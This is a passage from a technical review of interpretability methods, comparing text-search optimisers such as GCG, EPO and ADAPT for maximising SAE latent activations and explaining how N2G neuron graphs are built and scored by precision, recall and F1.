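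They measured success in two ways. The activation ratio is the activation of the text the search found, divided by that of the top dataset example. The activation rank is the place the text would take among the 15 strongest dataset examples, after removing duplicates. For example, if the strongest examples have activations of 10, 9, 8.8 and 8, a text with an activation of 8.5 has a ratio of 0.85 and a rank of 4. A rank of 1 means the text had a higher activation than all 15 examples, and a rank of 16 means it had a higher activation than none of them.

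The table shows the share of latents on which the method in each row reached a higher activation than the method in each column:

| | GCG | BEAST | EPO | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | n/a | 56.4% | 63.2% | 29.6% |
| BEAST | 43.6% | n/a | 50.2% | 12.8% |
| EPO | 36.8% | 49.8% | n/a | 21.4% |
| ADAPT | 70.4% | 84.0% | 78.6% | n/a |

ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of latents, BEAST on 84.0% and EPO on 78.6%. Its average activation ratio was the highest, or about level with the highest, in all six layers. Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. GCG and BEAST often failed on different latents, which supports the decision to combine a beam search with gradient-based swaps. ADAPT very rarely failed on latents where GCG succeeded.

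The experiment does not show which part of ADAPT produces the gain. Cardoso and colleagues tested GCG's weaknesses in detail, but they did not run ADAPT without its beam search, groups or second source of tokens. The beam search might account for most of the gain.

The comparison with EPO is the least fair of the three. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO for 300 rounds on eight texts, while Cardoso and colleagues ran it for 50 rounds on six, so each search tested at most an eighth as many candidates. Cardoso and colleagues also scored EPO on activation alone, although it selects most of its texts partly for fluency, with weights from 0.1 to 15 in this benchmark. GCG ran six separate searches that all maximised activation, and only the best result counted. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare EPO to a single GCG search that spends extra effort on fluent variants. The 78.6% shows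 that ADAPT finds higher activations in a short run, which may not hold for longer runs or for fluent text.

The number of separate searches may also explain why the two benchmarks disagree about GCG. In ContextBench, EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of latents, while here GCG beat EPO on 63.2%. ContextBench's fluency limits worked against GCG, which had no qualifying text for 22 of the 102 latents. But the limits do not fully explain the disagreement, because EPO's average was also higher, at 3.33 against 2.18, when Graham and colleagues counted texts of any cross-entropy. They ran GCG as a version of EPO with a population of one, three times per latent, while Cardoso and colleagues ran it on six texts. GCG's results vary so much from run to run that taking the best of six should help it considerably.

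These differences in set-up make it hard to combine results from separate papers. *TROPT* (2026) presents an open toolbox with shared implementations of many text searches, which could make it easier to compare them fairly.

### Whether fluency helps

Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG to test two possible benefits for latents. The penalty might keep the search from getting stuck in regions of gibberish, and so lead to higher activations. Or it might make the finished texts easier to interpret, even if they activate the latent less.

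For the first, they reused the 50 later-layer latents from their test of GCG's consistency and set the cross-entropy weight to 0.3, 1, 3 or 9. Higher weights led to lower activations across the whole set, so a constant penalty did not help GCG avoid local maxima. The test does not rule out a benefit from ADAPT's own penalty, which stays weak until the search has had time to find a high activation.

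For the second idea, three raters judged texts from GCG, GCG with a weight of 1, and ADAPT on 60 latents, made up of the same 50 and another ten on which a search had beaten the top dataset example. For each latent, the raters saw an explanation, the dataset examples and one text from each method in random order. They also saw the model's three most likely next tokens, because some latents are easier to understand from what they lead the model to predict.

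Raters gave a text 1 if it showed no recognisable pattern, 3 if the pattern was understandable only with the help of the explanation or examples, 4 if it clearly showed the pattern in a different form (such as another language), and 5 if the pattern was obvious and matched the examples. The raters agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

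The penalty made no clear difference to the ratings, but texts with higher activations were easier to interpret. For plain GCG, the correlation between activation and rating was 0.645, and nearly all the texts that activated the latent more strongly than the top dataset example were interpretable, even though the search did not favour fluency. ADAPT's texts received significantly higher ratings than those of either version of GCG.

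Cardoso and colleagues conclude that maximising activation recovers meaningful patterns rather than just exploiting quirks of the model. The correlation of 0.645 supports this only in part, since it accounts for about 42% of the variation in ratings. The ten extra latents may also have raised the correlation, because the researchers chose them for their high activations, and adding cases from one end of a range often has this effect.

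One of the three raters was an author of the paper, and the authors also wrote the explanations that the raters used as a reference. Random ordering hid which method had produced each text, but the author who rated them might still have recognised a method's style.

More importantly, the raters judged whether a text contained a pattern they already knew, which is easier than working out an unknown pattern from the text. The scale also reserved the top rating for texts that matched the dataset examples. A text that revealed something new about a latent, as the searches in ContextBench did with famous people from the past, could have received a lower rating than one that repeated the examples.

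The weight of 1 may have been too low to affect the ratings. Activations tend to be much higher in later layers, where the 50 latents came from. If a latent reaches an activation of 50, a text less fluent by 5 units of cross-entropy loses only a tenth of its score. Stronger penalties might have made the texts more readable, but the raters saw no texts produced with them.

Cardoso and colleagues tested only latents, and the result may not carry over to neurons either. An SAE latent ideally responds to one pattern, so even a garbled text that strongly activates it is likely to contain words related to that pattern. For a polysemantic neuron, a garbled text could mix words from several patterns, and a reader might need fluent context to tell the patterns apart.

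### Activating two latents at once

A search can also look for a text that activates two latents together, which is useful when few passages in a corpus combine both patterns. The difficulty is defining a score that rewards activating both latents rather than just one, because a search that maximises the sum of the two activations can end up increasing mainly the easier one.

Shabalin and colleagues tried the sum, the minimum and the maximum of the two activations before settling on a formula known as the L<sub>0.1</sub> norm. For activations *a* and *b*, it is

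$$\left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

The three pairs of activations below all have the same sum, but the formula strongly prefers the balanced pair:

| Activations | Sum | Minimum | L<sub>0.1</sub> norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 | 5,120 |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 1 | about 3,260 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The minimum of the two activations also favours balance, but the search can raise it only by increasing the weaker one, whereas increasing either activation raises the L<sub>0.1</sub> norm.

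They applied this to two latents in GPT-2 Small, the one for legalisation and another that activates on "Wonder Woman", and tried to activate both at the same token. They had first spent a few minutes trying to write such a text by hand. One attempt ended in "If cannabis was legalized Wonder-weed", but the first latent activated on "weed" and the second on "Wonder-". EPO found a text that activated both latents strongly, though neither reached its maximum, and it succeeded only when they gave fluency very little weight.

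Cardoso and colleagues used the same formula with ADAPT on latents from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. When they combined a latent for the Marvel films with one for words like "bit" and "little", the search produced a text that ended in "Avengers is bits". When they combined the Marvel latent with one for magnets, it found a text containing "Stark magnet", which refers to both subjects because Tony Stark is a Marvel character.

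The search failed for some pairs of latents. Two latents that each respond to a different word may be impossible to activate at the same token, because a token cannot be both words. The researchers had more success when one latent responded to particular words and the other to a broad subject, since a text can establish the subject and then end on a word that activates the first latent. They give examples for only three pairs, without the activations, so it is unclear how close the texts came to activating both latents fully or how often such a search succeeds.

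## Building an n-gram graph for a neuron

GCG, EPO and ADAPT produce strings that activate a neuron or latent, but someone still has to work out what the strings have in common. N2G instead builds its patterns from passages that already activate the neuron. It runs the model forwards on shortened or altered copies of each passage and records how the activation changes. Because it doesn't use gradients to optimise anything, it can't get stuck where the gradient is zero, but it only finds triggers close to its source passages.

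The pseudocode in Foote and colleagues' appendix ends with a step that searches for the combination of tokens with the highest activation. The main text does not describe this step, and comparing measured activations would not require a gradient.

The method was developed on a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. The model's activation function, SoLU (softmax linear unit), discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once, which makes each neuron more likely to have a single meaning. Building graphs for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on one graphics card, or a little over nine seconds per neuron.

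### Cutting a passage down to its trigger

N2G first finds the pivot token, where the activation peaks. If *a*(*k*, *x*) is the neuron's activation at token *k* of passage *x*, the pivot's position is

$$e = \arg\max_k \, a(k, x)$$

Everything after the pivot can go, because later tokens cannot affect the activation there. N2G also removes everything before the pivot, then puts the tokens back one at a time, from right to left. It stops as soon as the activation at the pivot is at least half of what it was in the full passage:

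$$\frac{a(e, x_{s:e})}{a(e, x)} \ge 0.5$$

Here $x_{s:e}$ is the passage cut down to the tokens from *s* to *e*, and both activations are those at the pivot.

Take an invented neuron that responds to phrases that introduce examples. One of its passages contains "Some birds cannot fly, for example penguins", and the activation peaks at 8 on "example". The shortened text has to reach at least 4:

| Text given to the model | Activation at "example" |
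|---|---|
| Full passage | 8 |
| example | 1 |
| for example | 6 |

N2G stops at "for example", so it reduces a 1,024-token passage to a two-token pattern. The words before "for" contributed 2 of the 8, but the graph does not show which of those words mattered.

Foote and colleagues chose the threshold of one half by experiment. It works best when the activation jumps at particular tokens, which they found to be typical of individual neurons. If the activation builds gradually over a long stretch of text, the point where it passes one half is arbitrary.

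Each passage also has only one pivot, so if the invented neuron reached 8 on "example" and 7.5 on "namely" in the same passage, N2G would not record the activation on "namely".

### How much each token matters

The shortened text may still contain tokens that make no difference. To find them, N2G replaces each token in turn with a padding token, a filler that carries no meaning, and measures the activation at the pivot again. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *N2G*, an earlier paper on the method, define the importance of token *k* as the share of the activation that disappears:

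$$I_k = 1 - \frac{a(e, \hat{y}_k)}{a(e, y)}$$

Here *y* is the shortened text, and $\hat{y}_k$ is the same text with token *k* padded. If padding "for" lowers the activation from 6 to 1, the importance of "for" is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

The later, longer paper inverts the fraction, dividing the original activation by the padded one. That version would give "for" an importance of 1 − 6/1, or −5, and more important tokens would get more negative scores. This contradicts the explanation next to the formula, which treats a token as important if the activation is much lower without it. The pseudocode does not resolve the contradiction because it mentions the importance value without defining it. The earlier paper's formula does fit the explanation.

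N2G treats a token as important if its score is above a threshold, and the earlier paper found that 0.75 worked well. This is a demanding standard, since padding the token has to remove more than three quarters of the neuron's activation. If padding "for" had left an activation of 2, its importance would have been 0.67, and N2G would have treated it as irrelevant.

Testing tokens one at a time can also miss context that several tokens provide together. Suppose another neuron has an activation of 8 at "goal" in a full passage, 1 on "goal" alone, 3 on "penalty goal" and 5 on "late penalty goal". Pruning stops at the three-word phrase. If replacing either "late" or "penalty" with a padding token leaves an activation of 3, each has an importance of only 0.4. N2G then marks both as irrelevant, and the graph predicts an activation of 5 on "goal" after any two words, although the activation on "goal"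 alone is only 1.

### Trying other words in the same place

A neuron that responds to "for example" may respond to similar phrases that its source passages don't contain. N2G looks for them with DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. It hides each important token in turn and asks DistilBERT which tokens are likely to fill the gap. It then runs each variant *y*′ through the model under study and keeps the variant if

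$$\frac{a(e, y')}{a(e, y)} \ge 0.5$$

Suppose that DistilBERT suggests "an" and "good" in place of "for":

| Text | Activation at "example" | Share of the activation on "for example" | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| for example | 6 | 100% | Yes |
| an example | 4 | 67% | Yes |
| good example | 2 | 33% | No |

Each variant's activation is compared with that of the shortened text, not the original passage. A shortened text may have only half of the passage's activation, and a variant may have only half of the shortened text's, so some patterns in the graph may activate the neuron only a quarter as strongly as the original passage.

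N2G tests only the substitutes that DistilBERT suggests. These are words that are common in ordinary text, so N2G never tests an unusual word that might activate the neuron more strongly. DistilBERT also has little context when pruning has removed most of the passage. In this case, it has to fill the gap before "example" with no remaining text about birds. Foote and colleagues chose DistilBERT partly because it uses the words on both sides of a gap, but here there are no words on the left.

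N2G replaces one token at a time, so it can miss phrases where two words have to change together. It also never replaces the pivot, so its graph for the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B could include "exmaple" or "ejemplo" only if the activation peaked on that word in one of the source passages.

### Storing the patterns in a trie

N2G now has a set of short texts that all end at a pivot. It stores them in a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a branch. It inserts each text backwards, starting with the pivot.

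Important tokens keep their identity in the trie. The others become "ignore" nodes, each of which matches any single token. At the end of each path is an end node, which holds the activation at the pivot divided by the highest activation the neuron reached anywhere in the training data:

$$\text{stored value} = \frac{a(e, y)}{a_{\max}}$$

If the invented neuron has a maximum of 10, the path for "for example" stores 0.6 and the path for "an example" stores 0.4. ("An" just reaches the importance threshold, since padding it lowers the activation from 4 to 1.)

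Suppose that the activation in a second passage peaks at 7 on "instance". Pruning cuts this passage to "take one instance", which has an activation of 5. Padding "take" lowers the activation to 1, so the importance of "take" is 0.8. Padding "one" only lowers it to 4, an importance of 0.2, so "one" becomes an ignore node. If no substitute for "take" is good enough, the finished trie has three paths:

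```
example ──┬── for ── end (0.6)
          └── an ─── end (0.4)

instance ─── any token ─── take ── end (0.5)
```

The graph stores values from the shortened texts, so it can underestimate the neuron's activation even on the original passages. It predicts 0.6 for "example" in the passage about birds, where the actual activation was 0.8.

In their earlier paper, Foote and colleagues added a path to the trie for every token in the shortened text whose activation was above half of the neuron's maximum, not just for the pivot. A single text could therefore contribute several activating tokens, but "an example" would get no path, because its activation is only 0.4 of the maximum.

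### Predicting activations on a new sentence

To predict the activation at a token, the program checks whether the token is one of the trie's pivots. If not, it predicts zero. Otherwise, it compares the preceding tokens with the branches below that pivot, moving backwards one token at a time. Whenever it reaches an end node, it records the value stored there. It stops when no branch matches or no tokens remain, then returns the highest recorded value, or zero if it never reached an end node.

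The sentence "We take this instance, for example, as an early example." has 13 tokens if each word and punctuation mark is one token. Ten of them are not pivots in the trie, so their predictions are zero. The other three come out as follows, with invented values for the real neuron:

| Token | Comparison with the trie | Predicted | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| instance | "this" matches the ignore node and "take" matches the next | 0.5 | 0.5 |
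| example (first) | "for" matches | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| example (second) | "early" matches neither "for" nor "an" | 0 | 0.4 |

Foote and colleagues made the same comparison on held-out passages and found that the graphs were more accurate for early layers than for later ones.

The error on the last "example" occurs because the trie stores patterns at fixed distances. It has a path for "an" immediately before "example", but none with a word in between. Adding a path with one ignore node would cover "an early example", but "an early and famous example" would need another path with three ignore nodes.

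A real neuron in layer 4 had this kind of dependency. Its response to "category: reptiles" also depended on an earlier "idae", the ending of scientific family names such as "Gekkonidae", and the number of tokens between the two varied. Foote and colleagues say that the neuron graph captures the important tokens and leaves out the distance. This is true of the graph they draw, but the trie underneath still needs a separate path for each distance.

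The trie also matches tokens exactly. "For" at the start of a sentence is usually a different token from "for", so the trie predicts nothing for "For example" unless a source passage or a substitute contained the capital letter. This matters less for code, where particular tokens often have to appear in a particular order. Foote and colleagues found clear graphs for neurons that respond to import statements in Go and Python, and suggest N2G may suit models trained on code.

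Some rules concern the relation between tokens instead of the tokens themselves. One neuron seemed to respond to almost any token in a repeated sequence, such as the last word of "red car … red car". A person can guess the rule from the neuron's graph, where the same tokens appear as both context and pivots. The trie can only list the repeated sequences it has stored, so it misses new ones. Foote and colleagues suggest comparing embeddings instead of exact tokens, which might let "such" match "for" but would not obviously help with repetition.

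The trie also cannot record that a token suppresses the neuron. If "not for example" left the invented neuron inactive, the trie would still predict 0.6, because the comparison reaches an end node at "for". Storing a longer path with a low value would not help, since the program returns the highest value among the matching paths. The program in the earlier paper returned the value of the longest matching path, so a more specific pattern could lower the prediction. But N2G stores only texts that activate the neuron fairly strongly, so it would rarely have such a pattern.

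### How the drawing differs from the trie

A trie with many repeated branches is hard to read, so N2G also draws a simplified version. It removes the ignore nodes and end nodes, then merges identical tokens at the same depth. Pivots are red, brighter for higher activations, and context tokens are blue, brighter for greater importance. Tokens where a path can end have a bold outline.

The drawing leaves out information that the predictions depend on. For the invented neuron, it shows "take" directly before "instance", so a reader might expect the neuron to respond to "take instance", but the trie requires exactly one token between them.

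Merging can also suggest phrases that the trie does not contain. Suppose a trie contains "as for example" and "see for instance". The drawing has a single "for", connected to both earlier words and both pivots, so a reader can also trace "see for example" and "as for instance". The neuron might respond to those phrases too, but N2G has not tested them, and the trie predicts zero for both.

On the other hand, merging can make a neuron's structure easier to see. One graph in the earlier paper has many possible first words and two pivots, all connected through the word "out". The neuron does not activate on "out", but it activates on either pivot only when "out" comes before it. In the trie, "out" appears separately under each pivot, which makes its role less obvious.

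Because the graphs consist of plain tokens, a program can also search them. In *DeepDecipher*, Garde, Kran and Barez (2023) published the graphs for the six-layer model on a searchable website. A search for "apple" returned eight neurons, and their graphs showed that five responded to the company and two to the fruit, with one unclear. Seven neurons had "hello" in their graphs, but none had "hola", which Garde and colleagues connect to the filtering of the training data for English text. A word's absence from the graphs doesn't prove that no neuron responds to it, because N2G uses only the passages that activate each neuron most strongly.

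Foote and colleagues also compared the graphs of different neurons. Among roughly 170 million pairs, they found 60 in which more than 90% of the pivots and more than 90% of the context tokens overlapped. One neuron in layer 1 and another in layer 4 had identical graphs. This shows only that the two neurons respond to the same patterns in a few of the passages that activate them most strongly. They could still differ on the rest of the corpus, although Foote and colleagues describe them as behaving identically.

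### Polysemantic neurons as separate subgraphs

If a neuron responds to unrelated patterns, their tokens may have nothing in common, and the drawing then splits into separate pieces. One graph that Foote and colleagues published has three such subgraphs, each for a phrase in a different language:

| Language | Phrase |
|---|---|
| Dutch | variations on "de betrokken" (roughly "the … concerned") |
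| English | variations on "a fun, over the top" |
| Swedish | "kollegers berättigade" (roughly "colleagues' justified") |

The subgraphs leave out the unimportant tokens, including parts of "betrokken". A written summary of this neuron would need a theme that covers all three phrases, or it would have to omit some of them, whereas the graph shows all three. Foote and colleagues suggest that this separation into subgraphs could make polysemantic neurons easier to interpret, but they say the idea needs more testing.

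The number of subgraphs is not a reliable count of a neuron's meanings, though. The drawing for the invented neuron has two subgraphs, one for "for example" and "an example" and one for "take … instance". Both introduce an example, and they are separate only because they share no tokens. A neuron that responded to "example" in five languages would probably have five subgraphs for one meaning.

Conversely, two unrelated patterns can appear in one connected graph. If a neuron responds to "the Hague" and "the boiler", and "the" is important in both, the drawing merges the two copies of "the" and so joins the patterns. The subgraphs are therefore best treated as candidates, which a reader can compare by meaning.

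A graph may also miss some of a polysemantic neuron's patterns, because the passages that activate the neuron most strongly may all contain the same pattern. Foote and colleagues expect N2G to capture less of a neuron's behaviour in typical transformers, which have more polysemantic neurons than the SoLU model.

### The choice of source passages

In their main experiment, Foote and colleagues gave N2G ten Neuroscope passages per neuron and kept the other ten for testing. Ten passages have at most ten pivots, and substitution never adds another, so each trie could contain at most ten different activating tokens. If a neuron responded to the names of two hundred animals, its graph would cover at most ten of them, however many substitutes DistilBERT found for the surrounding words.

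The passages are also the ones with the highest activations, and Garde and colleagues warn that a neuron's behaviour on these may not represent its behaviour in general. The invented neuron's top passages might all contain "for example", even if most of its activity came from weaker responses to words like "including".

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) changed how the graph is built when it applied an improved N2G to SAE latents. It used up to 16 examples per graph, drawn at random from all those that activated the latent, even weakly. As before, it looked for the shortest text that kept at least half of the activation. It then checked which positions could be replaced by padding and turned those into wildcards that match any token.

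It also inserted a padding token at the beginning of the text to check whether the pattern depends on position. The original N2G does not check this, even though pruning moves the pivot from the middle of a long passage to within a few tokens of the start. If a latent responds to the first word of a document, for example, the padding token should lower its activation, and the graph can record that position matters.

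Random sampling makes the graph more representative of the latent's usual behaviour, but 16 examples still cannot cover all the words for a latent that responds to hundreds. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* uses N2G because it takes far less compute than having GPT-4 predict activations from a written explanation, but acknowledges that N2G captures only very simple patterns.

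## How well n-gram rules predict activations

Foote and colleagues tested the graphs' predictions against the real activations of every MLP neuron in their six-layer SoLU model. They counted a neuron as firing at a token if its activation was above half its maximum in the training data, and applied the same threshold to the graph's predictions. For the invented neuron in the previous section, the path for "for example" (0.6) counts as a prediction that the neuron fires, but the path for "an example" (0.4) does not.

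### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. Recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicts. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the invented neuron fires at 20 tokens in ten passages, and its graph predicts 24 firings, 16 of them correct. Precision is then 16/24 (0.67), recall is 16/20 (0.80), and F1 is 0.73.

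F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If a neuron fires on 20 tokens across ten passages of 1,024 tokens each, a rule that predicts a firing at every token has a recall of 1 but a precision of 20/10,240, or 0.002. The average of these two scores is 0.5, while F1 is 0.004.

### N2G against two lookup tables

The researchers tested each graph on the ten Neuroscope passages that they had not used to build it. They compared N2G with two simpler methods that used the same ten training passages. Token lookup stores the highest activation the neuron reached on each token and predicts that value wherever the token occurs. The 5-gram lookup does the same, but the five preceding tokens must match as well. Each cell below gives the scores of N2G, token lookup and the 5-gram lookup, in that order, averaged over the neurons in a layer:

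| Layer | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.68** / 0.53 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.45 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.89 / 0.13 |
| 1 | **0.65** / 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.36 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.90 / 0.14 |
| 2 | **0.55** / 0.37 / 0.17 | 0.56 / 0.29 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.85 / 0.14 |
| 3 | **0.45** / 0.30 / 0.18 | 0.45 / 0.23 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.82 / 0.16 |
| 4 | **0.38** / 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.39 / 0.22 / 0.89 | 0.66 / 0.78 / 0.16 |
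| 5 | **0.37** / 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.20 / 0.86 | 0.68 / 0.81 / 0.26 |

N2G has the best F1 in every layer, but its F1 falls from 0.68 in layer 0 to 0.37 in layer 5, where more than 60% of its predicted firings are false alarms. Precision falls further than recall, which suggests that the graphs for later layers leave out context that the neurons depend on. According to Foote and colleagues, recall drops because ten passages cover less of what a neuron in a later layer responds to.

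Token lookup's recall is an approximate upper limit on N2G's, because the lookup also stores every token that is a pivot in the trie. N2G's recall is 0.05 to 0.13 lower than the lookup's, but its precision is 0.17 to 0.28 higher. Pruning and the search for important tokens are therefore useful, since they distinguish N2G from a list of activating tokens.

The layer averages obscure large differences between neurons. In layer 5, the average precision of 0.38 and average recall of 0.68 would give an F1 of 0.49, but the average F1 is 0.37 because the researchers calculated F1 for each neuron before averaging. Such a gap arises when many neurons have one high score and one low one. For example, if one neuron's graph had a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1, and another's had the reverse, average precision and recall would both be 0.5, but each graph's F1 would be 0.18.

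### Why ordinary text would be a harder test

The test passages are all among the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly in the training data. Firings are much rarer in ordinary text, so false alarms matter more there. The invented neuron's graph had 16 correct predictions and 8 false alarms in ten passages. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 passages also contains 20 firings, and the graph again finds 16 of them. If false alarms occurred at the same rate per passage, there would be 800, and precision would fall from 0.67 to 0.02. Even at a tenth of that rate, precision would be only 0.17.

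The firing threshold also excludes weaker activations. The "example" neuron in Pythia-12B reached an activation of 10.2, and many unrelated texts activated it up to about 5, just under half of that. A test with N2G's threshold would count the neuron as not firing on any of those texts.

The scores cover only firings, so the many tokens where a graph correctly predicts no firing don't raise its score. Results from an earlier version of the method support this choice. Foote and colleagues scored firings and non-firings separately for 50 random neurons in each layer. For non-firings, precision, recall and F1 were 0.99 or higher in every layer, including layer 5, where F1 for firings was 0.42. A rule that never predicted a firing would score about as well on non-firings.

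Some test passages also seem to repeat phrases from the training passages. The 5-gram lookup can predict a firing only if the same six tokens occur in both sets of passages. It still found 26% of the firings in layer 5, compared with 13% in layer 0. Foote and colleagues attribute the increase to later neurons depending on longer and more specific context. The neurons may respond to standard wording that recurs in many documents. In the earlier paper, the graph for one layer 3 neuron was about software licensing, where such wording is common. A graph built from one copy of a licence would predict firings well in another copy, even if it had captured nothing more general.

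The SoLU model also made the test easier, since its neurons are less often polysemantic than those of typical transformers. Foote and colleagues expect later layers to be a bigger problem in larger models.

### Longer contexts in later layers

To test how much neuron activations depend on context, Foote and colleagues took 100 neurons from each layer and gradually removed the tokens before the pivot. They recorded the activation at the pivot after each removal and called the resulting curve an activation trajectory. The average trajectory is shallower in later layers, which means activations there depend on a longer stretch of text.

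Individual neurons' activations usually change in jumps, even though the average curves are smooth. If one neuron's activation jumps when the second preceding token is present, another's at the fifth and another's at the eleventh, the average over many such neurons rises gradually. A gradual average therefore doesn't show that neurons add up small contributions from many words. The jumps are encouraging for N2G, which is based on the assumption that only a few tokens matter.

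The trajectory of the layer 4 neuron that responds to "category: reptiles" shows such jumps. It starts with the five tokens of this phrase. Further back, the activation and the importance score both spike at each "idae". These spikes are irregularly spaced, which the trie handles badly, so rules like this probably account for some of the errors in later layers.

### Searching and comparing graphs

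A graph can be useful even if its predictions are mediocre, because a program can search and compare thousands of graphs. The graphs also take little compute to build. Building them for the whole model took 48 hours on a Tesla T4, a modest graphics card.

Foote and colleagues searched for graphs in which the same token appeared both as a pivot and as context. They found many neurons that activate on repeated tokens, including the one that seems to respond to almost any repeated sequence. A search by topic would have missed that neuron because its tokens have no common subject. They connect it with induction heads. An attention head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer, each with its own way of drawing on earlier tokens. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current text and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next.

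They also considered why 60 pairs of neurons had nearly the same graph. One possibility is superposition, which spreads a pattern over several neurons. Another is dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, so a model benefits from storing important patterns more than once. In either case, disabling only one neuron of a pair might do little to remove a behaviour such as toxic output.

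Graphs might also show how later neurons build on earlier ones. Foote and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that responds to imports of common Python packages. They suggest that such a neuron could combine several earlier neurons, each responding to one package. They also suggest that a program could look for neurons whose patterns are a subset of another's. This search would only produce candidates, since two neurons can respond to the same text without one feeding into the other.

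### Token detectors in larger models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that short token patterns describe almost perfectly. They recorded activations in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, code and other sources. OPT neurons use a ReLU, so their activations are either zero or positive, and the researchers counted every positive activation, however weak.

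They identified what they call token-detecting neurons in three steps:

1. Keep the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. For each neuron, keep only the tokens that activate it at least 95% of the times they occur.
3. Keep the neuron if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

A rule that lists a detector's tokens therefore has a precision and a recall of at least 0.95. This threshold is much higher than N2G's averages in its best layer, which are 0.67 for precision and 0.84 for recall, and it applies to ordinary text and weak activations.

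The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such detectors, more than any of the smaller models, but they make up only about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million MLP neurons. Most detect variants of a single word. For example, a neuron in layer 5 responds to "weather" and "Weather", each with or without a space before it, and another in layer 10 responds to "school", "schools", "schooling" and similar tokens. Each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers do not. No single layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover over 10,000.

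Voita and colleagues applied the same 95% thresholds to three-token sequences, with up to 50 sequences per neuron. Larger models again had more of these detectors, and the number of sequences they covered rose sharply at 30 billion parameters.

These neurons are concentrated in the first half of the network, which fits the decline in N2G's scores in later layers. The first half also contains many dead neurons. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons never activated on a collection of more than 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers represent simple patterns, such as words, which are few enough for some to have their own neuron, while later layers represent finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the available neurons.

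Some neurons respond to position, which no list of tokens can describe. To find them, the researchers measured how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron is active. If $r_p$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position *p*, *r* is its average over all positions, and *T* is the number of positions, this mutual information is

$$I = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{p=1}^{T} \left[ r_p \ln \frac{r_p}{r} + (1 - r_p) \ln \frac{1 - r_p}{1 - r} \right]$$

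The mutual information between position and whether a neuron is active is zero if the neuron is active equally often at every position. It is ln 2 (about 0.69) if the neuron is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second. Voita and colleagues counted neurons above 0.05 as positional. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons each respond to particular ranges of positions, and together they cover every position in the text.

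The 350-million-parameter model is an exception. It has no dead neurons, and short lists of tokens do not account for its activations as they do in the other models. Unlike the others, it normalises its activations after the attention and feed-forward blocks. If such a small design change can have this effect, the results for OPT may not carry over to other kinds of model.

### N2G as a score for sparse-autoencoder latents

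A graph's accuracy can also be used to evaluate the unit it describes. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* used N2G in this way to compare SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small. The OpenAI researchers wanted a measure that penalises overly broad explanations. In their example, a unit activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" scored well under OpenAI's earlier method, in which GPT-4 predicts activations, because scores depended far more on recall than on precision. Measuring precision with GPT-4 was too expensive, so they used N2G.

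The researchers measured each graph's recall on 16 random activations that they had not used to build it. Some of these activations are weak, so this test is broader than the original one. Two latents illustrate the range of results. The graph for one has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it is almost always right when it predicts an activation but misses nearly half of them. The graph for the other has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05, which makes it practically useless.

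The limit of 16 source examples per graph also restricts recall. The same work estimated how many different tokens each latent responds to, giving more weight to tokens that activate it strongly. The estimate was below 100 for about a quarter of the latents and reached 1,000 for some of the others. If a latent responded equally to 100 equally common tokens, a graph with 16 pivots could find at most 16% of its activations.

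SAEs with more latents, and fewer active at once, were generally easier to describe with N2G. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* highest latents at each token and sets the rest to zero. N2G's recall was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for latents from ReLU SAEs of the same size with a similar number active at once, though its precision was slightly lower. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer weak activations on unrelated text.

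Very common activations can inflate the scores. An SAE with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active at every token, seemed easy to explain. If a latent is active on 40% of all tokens, a rule that always predicts activity has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57, even though it doesn't identify what the latent responds to. The scores also don't account for how strong each activation is.

To deal with both problems, the researchers replaced the latents with N2G's predictions and ran the rest of GPT-2 Small on the result. If the predictions were good, the model should still predict the next token well. They first multiplied each latent's predicted activation *s* by a constant that brings it as close as possible to the real activation *a*. The constant *c* that minimises the average squared error is

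$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[s a]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

In this test, latents that are active more often matter more, and both missed activations and false alarms worsen the model's predictions. The model did better with N2G's explanations than with explanations based only on pairs of adjacent tokens. It did best with large SAEs that had few active latents. So the graphs preserve some of the information GPT-2 uses, though pairs of tokens are a weak baseline.

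SAEs with higher N2G scores can do worse on other measures. With more latents active at once, the graphs became less accurate, but the SAEs did better at recovering known concepts such as the sentiment of a review, and each latent affected fewer of the model's output tokens. Similarly, earlier layers had more accurate graphs, while later layers did better on the other two measures. Selecting SAEs by N2G score alone would favour latents that respond to simple token patterns.

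### Gaps, absences and counts

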